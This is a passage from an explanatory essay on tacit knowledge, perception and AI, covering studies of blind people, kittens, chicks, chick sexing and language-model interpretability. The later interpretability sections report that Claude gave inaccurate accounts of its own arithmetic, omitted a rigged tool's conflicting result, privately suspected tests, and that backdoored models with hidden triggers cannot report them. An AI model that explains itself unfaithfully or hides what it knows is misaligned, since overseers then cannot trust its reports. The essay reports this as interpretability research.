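In 2025 Muttenthaler and colleagues used this to change the networks. They first adjusted one model, the "teacher", to predict people's choices. They then used it to predict choices for far more new sets of three pictures than people could have judged, and trained other vision models to match those predictions. They tested these models on fresh human judgements at several levels, from broad distinctions such as animal or vehicle to fine ones such as two breeds of dog. The retrained models matched people's judgements more closely at every level, and were less certain where people were less certain. Retraining also made them better at learning new categories from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar kinds of picture.

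The people who made the original choices never had to explain them, and many could not have. Their tacit knowledge passed into the networks through examples, as the chair labellers' did. But someone who leaves out the armchair may be relying more on what they know about animals than on what they see. A network could match such choices very well and still fail to find its way through a maze.

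## Can perceptual knowledge be had without senses or movement?

Someone who sorts animals by appearance may rely on what they have seen or on what they know about animals, but people who have been blind from birth can rely only on what they know. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that such a person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but might suppose that yellow was a texture. If he was right, language cannot replace everything the senses supply, and a model that learns only from text must lack something too.

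### Sorting animals by colour

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two together. The correlation between the groups' counts was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put white animals (polar bear, sheep and swan) in one pile and pink ones (pig and flamingo) in another, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

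Yet the sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. When they described their piles, they agreed on a few colour words but used many different words for shapes. If blind people learned how animals look by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red. Language had therefore conveyed shape better than colour, even though sighted people found shape harder to describe.

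Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied, based on large collections of text, that what sighted people say is a poor guide to animals' usual colours. This seems plausible, since people rarely mention that a crow is black. Blind people may have done badly on colour because nobody had told them the colours, in which case the experiment doesn't show that they couldn't learn them by being told.

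Blind people's knowledge also tends to be less detailed. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that both groups in the animal study ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted people ranked bears above cows. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people mimed animals less often than sighted people, but the two groups did not differ in this way for things people can pick up and use.

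Blind people understand how colour works, even where they don't know particular colours. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes research in which they understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, were likely to have. On average, a blind person's guesses correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59, and a sighted person's at 0.72. Blind people's guesses closely followed how useful it would be for the object to have many colours. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that colours grab a child's attention.

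A text-only version of GPT-4 did the same task, and its guesses correlated at about 0.5 with each group's. The objects came in pairs of the same shape, such as the two books. For the difference in colours within each pair, GPT-4's answers correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). Although it had never seen a manual, it referred to "most I've seen" when explaining its answer about manuals.

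### Ratings from models without senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had GPT models rate how similar two sounds, colours or flavours were. The models received only descriptions, such as a six-character code for a colour. The best correlations with people's judgements were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a violin. People also disagree with one another at times, and for consonants the correlation between two halves of the human group was only 0.46.

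Some of these judgements require no knowledge of what anything looks or sounds like. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, each from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), a common orange is (255, 165, 0) and pure blue is (0, 0, 255). The distance from red to orange is 165 and the distance from red to blue is √(255² + 255²), or about 361, so arithmetic is enough to show that red is closer to orange. The models also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do, but introductions to music explain that an octave is a doubling of frequency. No simple formula gives the taste of quinine or the sound of an oboe, and the models did worse on taste and timbre.

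*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered far more concepts. Four models rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales that psychologists had already used with people. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another.

| Kind of scale | Example | Comparisons in which a model did as well as a person |
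|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | How exciting is a flower? | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | How far do you experience a flower by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | How far do you experience a flower with your torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. Unlike GPT-3.5, it had been trained on images, and it improved most on scales related to vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of 0.27 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4's.

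The images may not explain GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, because the two models differed in other ways too. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch and taste as on colour. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports that models trained on pictures were no better at distinguishing sensory contrasts than similar models trained only on text. BERT, a small text-only model from 2018, had the best score, 72%.

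Part of the shortfall may come from how models answer. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. They compared which words the model rated similarly with which words people rated similarly. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the correlation for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. A few thousand ratings could hardly have taught the model what people touch, smell and kick, so it had probably learned much of this from text already.

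A study of newer models supports this. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People often mention feelings and inner states, whereas the models mostly produced associated words. The researchers counted how often each kind of property came up for each word. No model's counts correlated above 0.37 with people's, whereas counts from two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. When the models instead rated words on named scales such as colour or emotion, the best reached 0.76, against 0.89 for people. Models apparently encode a good deal about which experiences go with which words, but don't use it as people do unless prompted.

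Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a powerful enough learner can acquire a compressed model of the world from language, because language contains abstractions that people have refined over generations. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, agree that text conveys how concepts are related, but think that only the senses can supply the content of those concepts. The evidence fits both views. A model can learn that people smell roses more than they hear them, and that a rose smells sweeter than a goat. This knowledge about perception differs from the knowledge that lets someone recognise a rose by its smell. Similarly, a full description of Gold's face would not have enabled Fuchs to pick him out.

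### What someone could do in a photograph

Images might supply what text lacks, but a model trained on photographs still hasn't moved through any of the places in them. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by collecting descriptions of 40 unpublished photographs from 2,043 people and 18 multimodal models. Some tasks were about the objects in the scene, the likely smells or the mood. Others were about what Gibson called affordances, such as where someone could sit or how to direct a blind person through the scene.

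The researchers scored each model's descriptions by how far they were from people's descriptions. A score of 0 meant they were as close to people's descriptions as those were to one another, and 1 meant they were as far away as a description of a different photograph. Scores on affordances were about 0.18 worse than the average for the other tasks. Rewording the request did not help, and newer models did no better. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that picture captions rarely mention what a person could do in a scene, presumably because it is obvious to anyone with a body.

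The score measures similarity to people, not correctness. A model that listed every safe place to sit might score worse than one that, like most people, named only the sofa. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better. If captions leave out affordances, the models' shortfall could also come from missing data rather than from the lack of a body. To test which explanation is right, researchers need to compare learners that see the same things but differ in whether they move.

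### The kitten that rode

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate seeing from self-produced movement. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other rode in a basket at the opposite end of a pivoting bar, which moved it whenever the first kitten moved. Both kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only the first changed what it saw by walking.

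After some days, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws when someone carried them towards a surface, and they blinked at approaching objects. On a sheet of glass with a pattern just beneath one side and far below the other, they kept to the side that looked shallow. The kittens that had ridden did not reliably do any of these things. Many people have taken this to show that seeing depends on acting.

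But all these tests measured how the kittens moved. A rider might have seen the drop but not known how to steer away from it. The riders caught up after two days of running about in the light, which suggests that they had little left to learn. *Hard-to-Find Classics 10*, a teaching summary of the experiment, gives other explanations for their failure, including that they may have paid less attention because nothing depended on what they saw. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk about still learned to avoid the drop if they had moving toy cars to watch.

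Hein, Held and a colleague strengthened the original case in 1970 by giving each kitten both kinds of experience, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while it rode. The kitten could later guide its paws using the eye that had been open during walking, but not the other. This rules out weakness or fear caused by riding as the explanation, though the kittens may still have paid less attention while riding. Kittens evidently need to move to learn to guide their paws by sight, but the evidence that they need to move to see depth is much weaker.

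### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

Meta's video network V-JEPA 2 learned without moving, from more than a million hours of video in which other people moved and chose where to point the camera. In 2025 Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta tested how much more it needed before it could act. They added a second network and trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The second network learned to predict how the list of numbers V-JEPA 2 uses to represent the scene would change after each movement.

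The robot then planned its movements from a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. A program tried many sequences of movements in the network and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the goal picture. The robot made the first movement, took a new picture and planned again. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data, and compared it with Octo, a program that had learned by imitating how people control robots.

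| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup it is holding | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box it is holding | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only about 20 attempts, and the longer tasks required pictures of the intermediate steps. Octo also differed from V-JEPA 2 in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the video contributed. Still, a network trained mostly on video needed very little data about actions to use what it had learned. This fits Pearl's argument about the lamps, since a fairly small number of interventions can show what the arm causes.

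The network needed data about movement, but it didn't have to produce the movement itself, because people had controlled the arm by hand during those 62 hours. V-JEPA 2 did badly on IntPhys 2, so a network can evidently learn enough to move a cup even if its measured surprise doesn't rise when an object vanishes.

### Chicks with a controlled past

Kittens and video networks differ in both their experience and what they start with. Researchers can separate the effects of these two differences by raising animals in completely controlled surroundings. Chicks suit this method well because they can see and walk soon after hatching.

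In 1970, Wayne Hershberger tested whether the assumption that light comes from above is learned. He raised chickens in cages lit only from below and taught them to respond differently to real bumps and dents. He then showed them photographs in which only the shading distinguished the two. The chickens responded as if the light came from above, although it had never done so in their lives. Twenty years earlier, Eckhard Hess had found that chicks raised this way came to peck more at pictures of grain lit from below. But those chicks could have learned which pattern of light and dark went with food without seeing any depth in it.

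Hershberger's result is strong evidence that chickens are born with the assumption that light comes from above. People may be born with it too. Adams and colleagues shifted it in adults within hours, but an inborn assumption can still be adjustable.

Justin Wood and his colleagues raise chicks in chambers whose walls are screens, so that the only objects the birds see are virtual. A newly hatched chick treats the first prominent moving object as its mother and stays near it. In a 2013 experiment, Wood showed each chick a single object from a narrow range of angles during its first week. In the second week, he showed that object on one screen and a different one on the other. The chicks usually went to the familiar object, even when it appeared from angles they had never seen. In later experiments, chicks that had watched the object jump from one view to another recognised it from new angles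 much less well than chicks that had seen it move smoothly.

In 2024 Lalit Pandey, Wood and colleagues built a copy of the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around it, and trained neural networks on what the chick would have seen. Networks that learned to treat images close together in time as similar could recognise the object from new angles. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same views as the real chicks. This weakens the claim that networks always need far more data than animals, because a few days' worth of views of one object was enough for both to learn this one skill.

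The match does not extend to everything chicks know. Wood, Spelke and colleagues, also in 2024, raised chicks in a virtual world where an object that went out of sight always reappeared somewhere else, as if teleported. The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw an object behave normally. When tested, they still searched where the object should have been, just like chicks raised with normal objects. A network trained only on those scenes would presumably learn to expect teleportation. The chicks' expectation, part of what Spelke calls core knowledge, seems both inborn and resistant to evidence.

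### One child's recordings

Although nobody can raise a child in a box of screens, researchers can train a network on video of what a child has seen. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of SAYCam head-camera video from a single child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, pairing the images with transcripts of what adults were saying at the time. The network learned to give similar lists of numbers to images and words that occurred together, and different lists to those that did not.

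The researchers tested the network, which had no built-in knowledge of objects, on 22 words such as "ball" and "crib". For each word, it had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the pairings between what the child saw and heard during training, the score fell to about 27%, so the network had been relying on those pairings.

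The same year, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video, without any words. After a little extra training on labelled pictures, the best reached roughly 70% of the accuracy of a strong network trained on ImageNet, which is impressive given that it had seen little besides one family's surroundings. Bria Long and colleagues later released several hundred hours of recordings from a larger group of children, but networks trained on them still did worse than networks trained on photographs selected by people. Children learn from ordinary scenes, so networks seem to be worse than children at extracting what those scenes contain.

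These results suggest that a network can learn to recognise everyday objects without a body, although the recordings were made by a child who had one. The child turned towards interesting things, picked them up and brought them close, and adults named what the child was looking at. A network trained on the recordings benefits from this activity, like the kitten in the basket. Training on the same recordings gave networks almost no measurable benefit on the physics test, so what helps a network recognise a ball may not help it predict where the ball will go.

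### Sight at the age of ten

In 1688 the Irish scholar William Molyneux asked Locke whether someone born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would know which was which just by looking if they gained their sight. Both men thought the person would not.

In 2011, Held and colleagues reported a test of this question with five patients from Project Prakash, which treats blind children in India. The patients were aged 8 to 17 and had been blind from birth. Within about two days of gaining sight, they examined a toy block and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the first block and the pair, and 92% of the time when they looked at both. When they felt the first block and then looked at the pair, they were right only 58% of the time, not much better than guessing.

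They could tell the blocks apart by sight and by touch, but had to learn which look went with which feel. This is the strongest evidence that knowing about a shape, even from long experience of handling it, is not the same as knowing it by sight. They learned quickly, in one case improving greatly within five days, which suggests that a learner who already has both kinds of knowledge needs only a little experience to connect them, as V-JEPA 2 did with its 62 hours.

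Tapan Gandhi and colleagues tested nine newly sighted children on illusions in 2015. Gregory had thought that the Müller-Lyer illusion arises because viewers take the fins for corners of rooms and buildings, and correct for distance. If people had to learn this from looking at buildings, the children should have seen the lines as equal, but they saw the illusion straight away. So it does not depend on years of seeing corners, though it may still depend on some inborn rule about distance. Cataracts let some light through, so the children may already have had some visual experience.

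Other abilities took longer. Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues found in 2009 that newly sighted people saw a picture of overlapping shapes as a jumble of fragments. They could tell which parts belonged together when the shapes moved, but could do so in still pictures only after months. Rosenberg and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that people learn to see objects by moving about. But a shape can move while the viewer sits still, so the finding supports learning from motion in general, as the experiments with chicks do.

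### Whether evolution counts as training data

The background understanding that seems to be inborn is general, such as that objects persist when hidden and, at least in chickens, that light comes from above. Experience supplies the particulars, such as what a given object looks like from behind, how a seen edge feels and which animals are white. But supporters of the data-only approach can credit evolution with the general understanding, since animals that forgot about hidden predators left fewer descendants.

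This is true, but evolution is an unusual kind of training because natural selection acts on little more than how many offspring an animal leaves, even though the animal's eyes send it billions of signals. The result also has to fit into the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes. LeCun's estimate of the data a child's eyes have sent to the brain by the age of four is more than 100,000 times as large. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot list the strength of each. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that it must instead contain compact rules for wiring the brain, which allow an animal to do some things immediately and learn others quickly.

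In a neural network, the nearest equivalents to such rules are the design and the training method, not the training data. Researchers also found these partly by trial and error, keeping the designs that worked. Trained weights can play a similar role when someone reuses them for a new task, as Assran and colleagues did with V-JEPA 2, but no animal inherits its parents' learned connections.

Knowledge present at birth may still have been learned. In many mammals, the retina produces waves of activity before the eyes open, which make neighbouring cells fire together. The developing brain could use this activity to learn which cells are neighbours.

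The data-only approach may therefore be right that chickens' knowledge originally came from the world, but wrong about any one chick, which has some of that knowledge before it sees anything. A machine's expectation can come from video, a long search over designs or a programmer, and the result will be the same provided that the expectation works in the same range of conditions. But the source greatly affects how much experience the machine will need, and what happens when, like the chicks in Wood's chamber, it meets evidence that the expectation is false.

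## Can tacit knowledge be put into words?

Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell leaves open whether anyone could ever put that knowledge into words. One trade that many people thought impossible to explain turned out to depend partly on a difference that can be described in one sentence.

### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks early, since males eat feed and never lay. A rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching, but a bump the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent differs between the sexes from the start. Professional chick sexers look at it for about half a second. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), the sexers claim that they often have no idea how they decide, and just see that a chick is male or female.

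The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied a set of 18 photographs of these bumps on and off for almost twenty years without working out how males and females differed. He and a colleague then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed with it.

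Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. The sheet explained where to find the bump and said to look for a round shape, like a watermelon, in males and a pointed or flat one in females. Thirty-six students and staff with no experience sorted the 18 photographs, knowing that half showed males. Those at one university then read the sheet, while those at another did not, and everyone sorted the photographs again. Nobody was told which of their answers were right. Five professionals also sorted the photographs. Because many of the photographs showed rare types, the researchers estimated how each group would have scored if the types had been as common as they are in real flocks.

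| | Score on the photographs | Estimate for real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The group without instructions did slightly worse the second time, falling from 59% to 54%, so practice does not explain the improvement. After instruction, the novices also had trouble with the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between novices' and professionals' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

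The novices would still have done badly at the actual job. Professionals, who handle live birds and can press on the bump to see how its shape changes, reported a top accuracy of about 99.4% at nearly 1,000 birds an hour. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. On 1,000 chicks, someone who was right 89.8% of the time would have lost $26.72, while someone who was right 99.4% of the time would have made $7.84. The professionals said they needed two or three months to reach 95% but years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these types would speed this up, which would mean teaching with pictures as well as words.

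The sheet also relied on its readers' existing ability to see that a bump is round, which it did not explain. A convex shape looks convex from almost any angle, so they only needed to know where to look and what to look for. Instructions work only for someone who already has the skills they require, as Hertzberg pointed out about manuals. Some tasks may have no single difference to point out. A radiologist who senses cancer in half a second but cannot say where it is may be combining many weak signs, which would be much harder to explain in a one-minute sheet.

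### What written criteria leave out

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of an expert's judgement written criteria capture. They studied texts rather than images, and used judgements that people had already made, such as editors accepting papers, readers voting for jokes or programmers adopting one another's code. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, and set 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers would win prizes.

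For each task they compared three models:

- One used only measures that a program can check, such as whether a change to some code makes it fail its tests.
- Another added written criteria. An AI judge scored each text against them, for instance on whether small tensions keep a story's pages turning.
- The full model also learned from the texts themselves and people's verdicts on them, so it could pick up patterns that no criterion described.

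The gap is the full model's score minus the score of the model with written criteria. A score here is the chance that a model ranks a text people preferred above one they did not, so guessing gives 0.5. When the task was to predict readers' votes on stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured

(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

of what the full model could predict, leaving a gap of 43%.

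Overall, written criteria captured at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks still had gaps of up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding. On a mathematics website, programs that checked whether answers were correct hardly predicted which ones people accepted. Criteria such as a brief, clear argument predicted this better. The share that written criteria captured also varied with who was judging.

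| Judgement | Share captured by written criteria |
|---|---|
| Readers' votes on stories | 57% |
| How often other papers cite a paper | 58% |
| Whether a conference accepts a paper | 61% |
| Whether a paper wins a prize | 64% |
| Readers' votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Whether a story makes a best-of list | 100% |

Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues think this fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. The pattern is fairly loose, though, and jokes don't fit it well, since large crowds vote on them but the gap is small.

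Criteria that the researchers missed seem to explain little of the gap for the stories. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score only from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that searching further would bring it to about 0.668. The full model might also have learned things unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a story. Correcting for these lowered its score towards 0.73, which would shrink the gap to a little over a quarter.

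Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that some of the gap may come from the judge not having read enough, rather than from anything that people cannot state. Two people examined the texts with large gaps and found that they were often clear, surprising or original. "Original" is easy to write down as a criterion, but a judge that sees one text at a time may not know whether its idea is new. The full model had learned from thousands of other texts in the same field.

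Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. AI systems also proposed many of the criteria and applied them, so better judges might judge more accurately from the same written criteria. None of the tasks tests perception, but a similar experiment could compare a network trained on mammograms with one given only radiologists' written descriptions of them.

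Spangher and colleagues also cite research on food-safety inspectors, whose work does depend partly on what they see. Inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. Ryle would have expected this, because the inspectors already knew the rules and differed over how to apply them.

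### How a model explains its own arithmetic

Unlike Carlson's chicks or a sieve, a language model can answer questions about what it is doing, but its answers may not be accurate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Only one number of about the right size ends in 5, so the model answered 95. When asked how it got this answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

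The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to add separately, by predicting the answers to sums. Its training didn't require its explanations to match its method. People's explanations can also differ from how they actually made a choice. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned position.

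In both cases, the knowledge can be put into words. Two sentences are enough to describe either the model's method or the shoppers' preference for the right. But someone other than the model or the shoppers had to work out the description, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for the chick sexers.

A model can also work out something relevant and not mention it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. Its activations indicated that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied on that more than on the tool.

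Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what newer models write may therefore reveal less about how they reached an answer.

### Translating activity into text

Probing can find a property in a network's activations only if researchers already know which property to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that could describe activations without that knowledge. They used two more copies of the model they were studying. One copy receives the activations at some point in a text and describes them in a few hundred words. The other receives only the description and tries to recreate the activations. Training adjusts both copies to make the recreated activations as close as possible to the originals.

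The recreated activations scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Much of the variation in the model's activity had therefore survived being turned into words and back. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the words' meaning and not in a private code between the two copies. The missing part could be noise, detail that needs a longer description, or information that the model cannot express in language.

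Researchers can also use the descriptions to change what a model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was about grabbing a carrot. Before it began the second line, the description of its activity already mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and turned both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activity. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were rather garbled.

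However, the descriptions contain many false details. One for the carrot couplet included a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text. Errors about what the model was working out are harder to spot than errors about the text. General themes are more reliable than details, especially when they recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends checking any finding by other methods before trusting it.

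In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that methods for explaining networks have the same weakness and can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The risk seems greater when the explanation comes from a language model, which can write something plausible about almost anything. The mouse experiment is better evidence than sensible descriptions, because a made-up description would be unlikely to change the rhyme in the right way.

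Researchers disagree about how much they can learn by examining a network's parts directly. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image network, and one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. After some ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found that at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this result holds up, it matters for perception because the network works on images. But naming what each neuron responds to does not explain how thousands of them together distinguish two similar faces.

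Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which proved difficult. Lindsey reports that translating network activity into text is going better, and that the company bases its monitors for deployed models on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A related tool shows the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

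### Chess lessons without words

Networks may also have learned things that people have no words for. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became far stronger than any person. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a way to extract some of what it had learned. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it searched but did not choose. They kept the patterns that were uncommon in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

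Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. After studying AlphaZero's preferred moves, all four did better on new positions of the same kinds. The experiment was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or to the test. Still, these players had studied chess all their lives, so few people would find it harder to learn something new about the game.

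The researchers showed the grandmasters positions and moves without telling them what the patterns were, much as Polanyi's professor pointed things out in X-rays. What AlphaZero had learned could therefore pass to people without anyone first putting it into words. The grandmasters might later be able to describe what they had picked up, but the experiment did not require them to. This suggests that people can learn what a machine knows even when it has not been put into words, provided they already have enough skill to learn from the examples.

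### Whether networks know more than they can tell

A network's output does not include everything its activations contain, in many cases because nobody asked or because the network has learned to give a different explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, the translated descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. If the descriptions are right, Claude could easily have stated this suspicion but had not, rather like the laser builders who left out details they could have mentioned.

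Other cases may be closer to what Polanyi had in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that developers can train a model to behave differently when a hidden trigger appears, and that the model may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it. Like the people who learned to expect a shock after certain syllables, such a model has a state that guides its behaviour but that it cannot report.

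Whether someone has put knowledge into words depends on what the listener can do with the words. A printout of a network's weights contains everything the network has learned, and another computer could use it to recognise the same faces, but a person could not. Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet worked because its readers could already see roundness, and it would have been useless to someone who had just gained sight.

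We don't yet know whether the hardest cases in perception, such as recognizing a face, can be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained and tested their method on text, and a description of a face has to be more precise than a description of a passage's theme. Researchers could adapt Polanyi's police file into a test. They could translate a network's activity into words while it processes a photograph of Gold, give the description to people who have never seen him, and find out whether they can pick him out of a crowd.
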